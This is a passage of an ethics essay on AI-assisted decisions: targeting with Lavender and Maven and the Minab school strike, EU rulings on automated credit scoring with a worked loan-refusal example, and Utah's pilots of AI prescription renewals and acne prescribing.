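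Under the duty of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Before approving a proposed target, an officer needs good reason to believe that it is military today. Its presence on the list gives her that reason only if the list is usually right and someone has checked the entry recently.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This requires an estimate of who will be nearby when the weapon lands. An officer with only a few seconds has time to read such an estimate but not to make one. She also has to judge whether the advantage is worth the deaths. Even a lawful strike may be a mistake. An article in *War on the Rocks* describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is hiding near a cultural site while he quietly explores a ceasefire. Killing him might be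 legal but might wreck the talks.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military and calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Twenty seconds may be all that anyone has to check a target when a missile launcher is about to fire. So short a check is harder to justify for a building that has stood in the same place for years, and an attacker who chooses a fast pace cannot excuse a failure to check simply by pointing to the pace. Speed does have military value, and in Iran American planners wanted to paralyse the country's forces before they could respond. But holding back one doubtful target among a thousand would have done little to reduce the surprise.

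Finally, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. The Pentagon added a version of this rule to its law of war manual in 2023. An approver should therefore treat missing or outdated information as a reason not to strike. Software that lets her approve a strike with one click but requires a written explanation to refuse one encourages her to approve it anyway.

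Under these duties, a commander may still sign in seconds if other people have done the checking and she has good grounds to trust their work. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators should ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output.

### A hundred names at twenty seconds each

Suppose a system lists 100 people as fighters and is right about 90 of them. An officer spends 20 seconds reviewing each of the 100, which takes her about 33 minutes. For each person, her screen shows a name, a photograph, an address and a short summary of the evidence.

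The commander can see whether the photograph shows a child or whether the address is a hospital. But if the suspicious phone belonged to a cousin until last month, or the man left the armed group years ago, the mistake is in the sources behind the summary, and the entry looks just like a correct one.

If she catches a share *q* of the wrong nominations and never rejects a correct one, the share of approved names that are wrong is

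0.1 × (1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.1 × *q*).

Suppose three of the ten mistakes are visible on the screen. She rejects those three and approves the other 97 names, of which 7 (7.2 per cent) are wrong. If she checks only that each target is a man, and all ten wrong nominations are men, she catches none of them. If a 20-minute check of each name would catch eight of the ten, she would approve 92 names, of which 2 (2.2 per cent) would be wrong, but the work would take 33 hours, or a long shift for each of four officers.

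The law sets no probability at which doubt begins, so it is unclear whether a 7 per cent chance that someone is a civilian counts. Even if that figure is a statistic about the whole list, it gives an officer reason to doubt each name, including those that nothing on her screen suggests are wrong. But all intelligence has an error rate, and a rule that required certainty would forbid almost every attack. A sensible middle position is that attackers may not run a risk that they could greatly reduce by a feasible check. On that view, if four officers can be spared for a shift to check the list, 20 seconds per name is not enough.

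The officer may have no power to arrange that. Whoever decided that 90 per cent accuracy and 20 seconds were good enough could foresee that about seven in every hundred approved targets would be civilians, and bears more of the blame for those deaths than she does. But she can still test the list by picking 20 names at random and having someone examine them thoroughly. If a thorough check always reveals a mistake, she would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The test would take under seven hours, and she should refuse to approve names in bulk until someone has done it.

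The accuracy of Lavender's identifications was only part of the moral problem, because even a perfect list would not make the strikes proportionate. Suppose each strike hits a home and kills three civilians besides the target. The 97 strikes would kill 90 fighters and 298 civilians, including the 7 people wrongly identified as fighters. With no identification errors, 90 strikes would still kill 270 civilians. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army had at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

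### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

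The number of dead is disputed, but on every detailed count most were children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. American reports in March ranged from at least 165 dead (OPB) to at least 175 (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, 2026).

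Most accounts of the error start with old data. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 picture shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and, according to people involved in the Pentagon's investigation, became a recommended target for the first day.

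US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had a ten-person team working to prevent civilian harm that might have asked questions. Only one member remained after Hegseth's cuts to such units, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. A review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says the mission found no evidence of military use of the school and judged that the United States had acted recklessly, not just negligently. The mission also said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the school. That would be a different mistake from an outdated label, and a full account of the strike would have to explain both.

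### What part did AI play?

In March, Albergotti's sources dismissed AI as the cause and blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had maintained for years, and people had failed to notice changes in the images or to add public information about the school. An internet search could have revealed the school.

The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg in September agreed that the data were old, but added that some staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven did not check for outdated records, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the record was current, and treating it as evidence would be a form of automation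 bias.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said instead that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts may be right and concern different programs or people, but they call for different remedies. If there was no alert, someone should build one and teach staff what the system doesn't check. If staff dismissed the alerts, adding another will not help much, and the military needs a rule that nobody may strike a target until someone has answered every alert about it.

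The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack a school. The reporting also does not show whether Maven's ranking moved the site up the list. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth about Maven's role in identifying the school. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) reports that the Pentagon, citing the investigation, has given no public answer.

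It may be impossible to explain fully why a system nominated a target. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. *War on the Rocks* warns that a system that nominates targets in a way nobody can trace would prevent investigators from learning from a strike like this. If Maven kept no record of why it ranked a site where it did, investigators cannot tell whether the same fault put other schools on the list. They also cannot fairly clear or blame the staff who relied on the ranking. Before a strike, a military that uses such a system should therefore save what each person saw on the screen, including the ranking, the age of the data and any alerts.

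### More information and fewer mistakes

The case for these systems is serious, and Minab supports part of it. The 2019 note went unread for years because it was in the wrong database, and software that connects databases could have found it. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. *War on the Rocks* proposes going further, with an AI that argues against each nomination on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

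If such a check works, attackers may have a duty to use it. A precaution is required only if it is feasible, and a check that takes a computer a few seconds is feasible even at the pace of the Iran campaign. The argument is similar to the one for looking at a child's risk score, but stronger because the stakes are higher.

Fewer mistakes per strike do not guarantee fewer mistakes overall, however. Suppose a military makes 100 strikes a day and 5 of them hit the wrong target. A new system lowers the error rate to 2 per cent but lets it make 1,000 strikes a day, so 20 now hit the wrong target. Albergotti also sees this danger, although he expects automation to be more precise than people. A defender could answer that a faster campaign may end a war sooner and save lives in the end. That is possible, but it is a forecast about the whole war, and evidence that the software classifies buildings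 well does not support it. (Some people would object to machine-made target lists even if they reduced deaths, because they think that certain decisions must be human.)

### The responsibility gap

Even a careful military will sometimes kill the wrong people. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when learning machines cause harm, there may be nobody to blame. His argument, in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

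1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Some machines learn as they operate, so neither their makers nor their users can foresee and control everything they do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), adding the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon chooses to kill soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make bad choices. The officer who sent it out did not choose that target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who can act independently of an officer's orders but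 is not fully responsible for what he does. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow was writing about weapons that select their own targets. A commander who uses Maven can refuse any target, so she seems to have the control that Sparrow argues is missing, but she may still lack knowledge. Simpson, in *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, argues that gaps in blame can arise even when a human approves every action. He starts from a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo played a move that expert commentators thought was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. The move proved crucial to winning the game.

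Military systems may also recommend plans that look foolish, some of them brilliant and some as bad as they look. A commander who rejects such a plan can defend herself by appealing to accepted military wisdom, but she gives up the advantage the system was supposed to provide. If she accepts the plan and civilians die, she will have had the power to refuse it but perhaps no way to tell that she should have.

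This problem is real for surprising battle plans but less serious for most target lists, because people can find out whether a building is a school without superhuman insight. An officer who cannot follow the machine's reasoning can still have someone check its conclusion.

### Can anyone fill the gap?

One reply appeals to command responsibility. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. The Pentagon takes a similar position on AI, telling Lyngaas that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". But the doctrine holds commanders responsible for the crimes of subordinates, and a machine cannot commit a crime. The doctrine works well when staff used the machine recklessly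 and the commander should have stopped them. When everyone acted reasonably, simply declaring the operator responsible may turn that person into a moral crumple zone.

The decision to deploy the system is a firmer basis for blame. Someone who uses a machine knowing that it is unpredictable has chosen to take that risk, like a driver who speeds through a dark junction. A person can be at fault for a reckless choice without foreseeing the particular death it causes. Matthias's first premise therefore seems to me mistaken, or at least seriously limited, because a person can control whether to use a machine without controlling everything it does.

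Sparrow anticipated the reply that commanders already answer for artillery shells that go astray, but he thought it became less fair to blame them as weapons made more of their own choices. Whether blame is fair depends on what the commander knew. A commander who has seen test results showing that one nomination in ten is wrong knows enough to be blamed for those errors, however independently the machine produced them. But if the tests were thorough, the risk was low and the checks were good, deploying the system was permissible, and a death that follows may be nobody's fault.

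Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that such cases do not make the weapons impermissible. On their view, permissibility depends on whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, and governments have a responsibility to regulate their design accordingly. People accept a similar risk with bridges, which can collapse even when their engineers did everything right. But civilians in a war zone get no comparable benefit, and the attackers decide how much risk those civilians must bear. That is a reason to set a much stricter limit on the risk than an army would choose for itself.

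Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Although such an agreement cannot make an innocent person guilty, it can create a duty to investigate, explain and compensate. Bereaved families may need all three whether or not anyone was at fault.

On the present evidence, Minab looks more like the problem of many hands than a responsibility gap. People could have connected the 2019 note to the targeting database, kept enough staff to review the site or looked at a recent picture before firing. But the public still cannot tell who knew what. Officials say that the Pentagon's report has been almost complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it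 until after the elections. It had not appeared by early December. Defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions that would force its release, and Democrats plan wide-ranging investigations of the war when they take control in January, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*.

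## A borrower judged by a credit score

Families in Minab still have no official American account of why missiles hit the school. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of automated decisions about much smaller matters, and sometimes they get one. A refused borrower may see only the result, whereas a judge or a radiologist sees the machine's recommendation. She wants to know why the bank turned her down, whether its facts were right and what she can do next.

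### A score that decides

A German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA assumes, as the makers of bail scores do, that a person will behave much like other people with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

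That left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA said it had only calculated the score, and the lender, which had made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

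A German court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, everyone in OQ's position would face the same gap in legal protection.

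The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful in such cases unless one of the exceptions covered it. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

The ruling looks right, since a score that settles nearly every case is a decision, whatever the agency calls it. But it is hard to say when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60. The CJEU set no percentage, and SCHUFA may send both banks the same score, so whether SCHUFA is making decisions depends on how the banks use it. The refusal rate isn't conclusive, because a bank that carefully examined every low-scoring applicant might still refuse 98. A more useful test would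 be whether the bank's staff had other information, had the authority to lend anyway, and sometimes did.

### Ten euros a month

An Austrian case dealt with how much a credit agency must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough. The agency had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

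The agency sent her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court. There were also signs that the agency had given her false information. The score it sent her showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Providing a complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The system must be explained even if it is complex. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed if the data had been different.

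The word "actually" rules out a neat account of a method that the agency did not use. CK still needed a way to check whether the account was true. An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought she should get the formula, her own values and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The CJEU chose a compromise. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. That is better than in Wisconsin, where COMPAS's method stayed secret. But the ruling came more than five years after CK first won, over a contract that would have cost her about €600 in that time. Few customers would persist for so long, so regulators need to check explanations without waiting for one who does.

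### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to automated decisions. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions a person makes with the help of a system the Act classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision | Explain it, and make such decisions only under one of the three exceptions | Applies |
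| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer, such as a bank | Appoint competent overseers with the authority to act, and tell people that the system is being used on them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, but its effect is unclear |

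The delay comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It changed the dates for Articles 14 and 26 but not their wording. It also confirms that a type of system already on the market when the rules start to apply may remain in use without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system well after 2027.

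Article 86 would help a borrower whose application a loan officer had really considered. Her case might fall outside Article 22 because a person decided, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" to anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output. She would ask the bank for the explanation, not the agency. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

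It is unclear whether she can use this right yet, and a court will have to decide. Holistic AI's *Article 113* page gives the amended timetable, which postpones the chapter sections containing Articles 14 and 26 but not the chapter containing Article 86, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank could argue that no scoring system is high-risk before then. A borrower could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

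The EU may also change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the test of when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group EDRi, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automated decisions simply by having built its business around them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first counterproposal appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October. The summary in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) mentions no change to Article 22, and notes that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. For now, Article 22 is the same as when OQ applied for her loan.

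Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can also ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

### Why explain at all?

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People live under powerful institutions that they cannot easily avoid. To look after their interests, they need to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and how an institution applied those rules to them so they can object to a mistake or an unfair rule. A borrower who knows that missed payments count against her can pay on time, and one who learns that the agency has mixed her up with someone else can say so. An explanation can be valuable even when it concerns something she cannot change, such as her age,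 because she may persuade other people that lenders should not use that factor.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration. These duties are partly epistemic (about what the decision-maker knows) and partly practical (about what the decision-maker does). Suppose a borrower sends her bank a letter proving that a debt on her file is not hers. The bank fails in its epistemic duty if it never opens the letter, because it hasn't found out what it should know. It fails in its practical duty if it reads and believes the letter but still refuses her because of the debt. A lender that cannot tell what its system responded to may be unable to tell whether it has fulfilled either duty. Grant and colleagues consider this a strong reason against using opaque systems, but not grounds for an absolute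 ban.

An organisation can satisfy one of these accounts and fail the other. A conscientious loan officer who refuses to give reasons has considered the borrower but left her unable to object. A fully automated lender might explain its formula perfectly but ignore everything about her that the formula leaves out. Consideration seems more basic, since most people would rather have a fair decision than a clear explanation of an unfair one. But a borrower usually can't check whether she was considered except by asking for reasons.

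How much consideration a person is owed must depend on what is at stake. A half-hour review by an employee could cost a phone company more than it earns from several months of a €10 contract, so the company could more sensibly let a customer like CK pay in advance. A bank deciding on a mortgage can't use the cost of a review as an excuse for skipping it.

### Three letters

Suppose Lena applies for a loan of €8,000. Her bank lends automatically to anyone with at least 580 points, and she has 545.

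| Factor | Lena's record | Points | What would add points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 500 | |
| Net income | €2,400 a month | +60 | 1 for each extra €40 a month |
| Credit history | 7 years | +70 | 10 for each extra year |
| Time at address | 14 months | +10 | 30 after three years |
| Card balance | €2,550 of a €3,000 limit | −45 | 45 if below €1,500 |
| Unpaid phone bill | €180 | −50 | 50 if removed |
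| Total | | 545 | |

The bank could write: "Your score did not meet our requirements. We calculated it from your personal, financial and payment data, using a recognised statistical method." All of this is true, but Lena cannot use it to plan or object, and she does not even learn that there is a phone bill on her file.

Or it could write: "We would have approved the loan if your card balance had been below €1,500, or if your file had not contained an unpaid phone bill of €180." Either change would have raised her score enough, to 590 or 595 points. Three years at the same address would have left her at 575, which is too low. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations of this kind in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing its whole model. Lena can now pay off just over €1,050 and apply again. If the phone bill belongs to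 the flat's previous tenant, she can have it removed instead and pay nothing.

A letter that mentioned only the card would also have been true, but Lena might then have scraped together €1,050 to make up for a stranger's €180 debt. So a lender should tell a refused applicant about every entry that counted against her, as well as one change that would have helped.

Now suppose the bill is Lena's. She asks for a review, says she had cancelled the phone contract, and mentions a new job that pays €200 a month more. A loan officer replies: "I read your cancellation letter. It is dated two months after the period on the bill, so you did owe the money. Your new salary raises your score to 550. I can lend below 580 if there is good reason to think the score is misleading, but I have not found such a reason, and your card balance has risen for six months." Lena is no better off than after the first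 letter. But her evidence had a chance to change the result, and she can answer the officer, perhaps by explaining that the balance rose because she had to pay for the move.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the first letter would almost certainly fail and the second would probably pass. The third is close to what Article 22 requires when a customer contests an automated decision, although Article 22 sets no standard for how thorough the human reviewer must be. A language model could write that letter in seconds without anyone having opened Lena's file, so a regulator should look at the review records as well as the letters. If a bank has reviewed a thousand refusals and reversed none, its reviews are a formality unless its first decisions were nearly perfect.

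### Three objections to explanations

People are often opaque too. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. In the same way, a loan officer who rejects an applicant out of dislike for her accent may sincerely believe the reason was her income. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they hold people. Ferreira similarly treats a bank manager's loan decision as one of many social processes that shape people's lives without their having a full say. He accepts that people can at least in principle be asked for their reasons, unlike the most complex algorithms, but points out that some human decisions, such as those made behind closed doors, are hardly open to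 scrutiny either.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace scores with unrecorded hunches, but it does little to defend SCHUFA. Ferreira separates processes too complicated for anyone to follow from those someone has chosen to hide, and his defence covers only the first kind. SCHUFA withheld its factors and weights as trade secrets, so its scoring is the second kind. A machine is also easier to test than a person. The bank can enter Lena's application again with a smaller card balance and see whether the result changes, but a loan officer asked to reconsider her would already have met her.

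Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors may rightly use a system that nobody can explain if trials show that it works. A wrongly refused borrower would presumably rather have had the loan than an explanation. But an explanation can also help a borrower get the loan. Suppose that among 10,000 applicants an opaque model refuses 300 people who would have repaid, and a simpler one refuses 330. If the simpler model's explanations let more than 30 of those 330 point out a mistake and get their loans, fewer people end up wrongly refused than under the opaque model. Some applicants who would not repay might also use the explanations to get loans, and the bank would have to count them too.

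Lenders may rarely face this choice. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for well-organised data, such as payment records, simple models usually predict about as well as opaque ones. A lender that claims its opaque model is much better ought to show the difference on its own applicants.

Explanations can also mislead, since a company may pick the reason that sounds best or describe a simplified model that differs from the one it uses. Even a true explanation can be bad advice. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that a person may be unable to make the changes a counterfactual explanation recommends, or the changes may have side effects. If Lena changes jobs to earn more and has to move, she could lose her 10 points for time at her address. The bank may also have changed its model by the time she applies again.

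These are reasons to check explanations rather than stop giving them. A regulator could take a hundred refusal letters, change each application as its letter describes, and count how many the system would then accept. The bank could also promise to honour its letter for six months, so that Lena does not pay down her card only to be refused again.

### What does the borrower owe?

Philosophers have written very little about what decision-subjects owe decision-makers, though they have written a good deal about what decision-makers owe them. Most of the duties that decision-subjects have when dealing with human officials probably also apply when the decision is based on an AI's recommendation, but some are harder to apply.

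Lena's clearest duty is honesty. If she invents a salary, she deceives the bank and exposes it to a risk it did not accept. This is true even though only a machine will read the form, because people rely on the result. She must also answer truthfully if the bank asks about debts missing from her file. It is less clear whether she must volunteer a debt nobody asks about. In an ordinary sale the buyer is expected to ask, but a borrower who knows she cannot repay should not take the money, whatever her score.

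Lying in answer to a question is sometimes justified. German courts allow a job applicant to lie when an employer unlawfully asks whether she is pregnant, because refusing to answer would suggest that she is. The same reasoning could allow a borrower to lie when a lender unlawfully asks about her religion. It would not cover a merely intrusive question, such as how much she spends at restaurants, since her spending has some bearing on whether she can repay.

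A refused borrower has to do little to comply. She may not borrow in her sister's name to get round the refusal, but she doesn't have to agree with it, and she is free to try another bank. The duty is heavier where disobedience would endanger other people. Suppose an automated medical check suspends a man's driving licence and he is sure it is wrong. He should stop driving while he appeals, because his driving would endanger other people if the check turned out to be right. Ferreira defends guidance that people cannot check on the grounds that following it can let them achieve more together than they could alone. This offers some support for the driver's duty to comply, but the defence covers only processes that work and serve a worthwhile end. If the licensing authority gives him no reasons and no way to appeal, its claim to his obedience is weaker, though the danger to pedestrians is the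 same.

Gaming a score is harder to judge. Computer scientists call it "strategic classification" and study it mostly as a problem for whoever designs the system. They seldom ask whether the applicant does anything wrong. Lena could pay off €1,100 of her card debt, which would make her a safer borrower. She could instead move €1,100 of it to her partner's card for the one day in the month when the agency records balances. That would raise her score by the same 45 points but leave her as risky as before. Or she could forge a bank statement. Paying off the debt is what the bank should want, forgery is fraud, and the one-day transfer lies somewhere between the two.

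In favour of moving the debt, Lena tells no lie, and people tidy a house before a valuer comes. But the bank uses her balance to judge how she manages money, and she arranges it so that it misleads. Other borrowers may also pay for this. Suppose 4 per cent of 1,000 ordinary borrowers default, and another 100 people, 10 per cent of whom will default, get loans by moving their debts. The bank then has six more defaults than if the newcomers had been as safe as they looked. At €5,000 per default, the cost is €30,000. If the bank passes that on, each borrower pays about €27, which is a small sum but one Lena has no right to take from them.

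Her position changes if the phone bill is a stranger's and the agency has ignored her requests to remove it. A correct file would give her 595 points. With the bill still there, the one-day transfer gives her 590, so the bank gets a fairer estimate of her than it would without the transfer. Since she has tried to have the file corrected and gets no more than she was due, the transfer seems permissible, provided she does not lie if the bank asks about it.

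Lenders sometimes say they keep their methods secret to prevent gaming. This argument is stronger for factors that borrowers can easily fake. If Lena learns that her card balance counts, the easiest lasting way to raise her score is to owe less. If the make of her phone counted, she could raise her score temporarily by borrowing a better phone. A lender that has to hide a factor because borrowers could fake it has a reason to look for a better one. German law already forbids lenders to rely on a score calculated only from address data.

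## An AI that prescribes without a doctor

In the EU, someone refused a loan by an automated system can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Utah is testing whether a person needs to review an AI's prescriptions before they are issued. The state normally allows only doctors and certain other licensed clinicians to prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set such rules aside for one company at a time, initially for up to a year, while it collects evidence on whether they are still needed.

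### Renewals and acne cream

The company Doctronic runs the older pilot, which covers renewals of drugs a clinician has already prescribed. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. The system checks her answers against a prescription database, then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

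The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances such as opioids, but it includes some that carry serious risks. For example, wrongly renewing a prescription for the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban could contribute to a serious bleed, and missing a renewal could contribute to a stroke.

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which an app issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the patient scans her face and fills in her medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and other topical medicines. Some answers, for example that the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, trigger a "hard stop", which blocks the prescription or sends the case to a physician.

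Both pilots reduce human review in stages.

| Physician's check | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (first prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Reviews a sample | 5 to 10 per cent a month | At least 10 per cent a month |

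According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions. The same page describes the final sample as monthly, but KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* and some other reports describe it as weekly.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet two conditions besides treating enough patients. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and miss no hard stops. An app that sometimes misses hard stops could still meet the second condition by chance. If ten of the first hundred patients should trigger a hard stop, an app that misses one such patient in ten has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing none of them. Nolla's chief medical adviser,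 Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests are reassuring about hard stops only if they included plenty of patients whom the app should turn away.

### Five months of renewals

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the early results the state has published for Doctronic. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI sent the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of them.

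Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would hold back about 65 of them. If each review took three minutes, that would be 36 hours, or about 33 minutes for each renewal held back. Whether the reviews are worth that time depends on what would have happened to those 65 patients. In early reports to the state, Doctronic rated the risk in such disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. But 91 per cent agreement would fall short of the 95 per cent that Nolla has to reach, and Doctronic's list contains more dangerous drugs than Nolla's.

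Agreement can also overstate how safe the system is. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not know about it either. The officer approving targets from a summary on a screen had the same problem.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. A physician was still approving every renewal, so the safety record reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians and is weak evidence about what the AI would do alone.

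### What a monthly sample can catch

If a share *e* of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong ones is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

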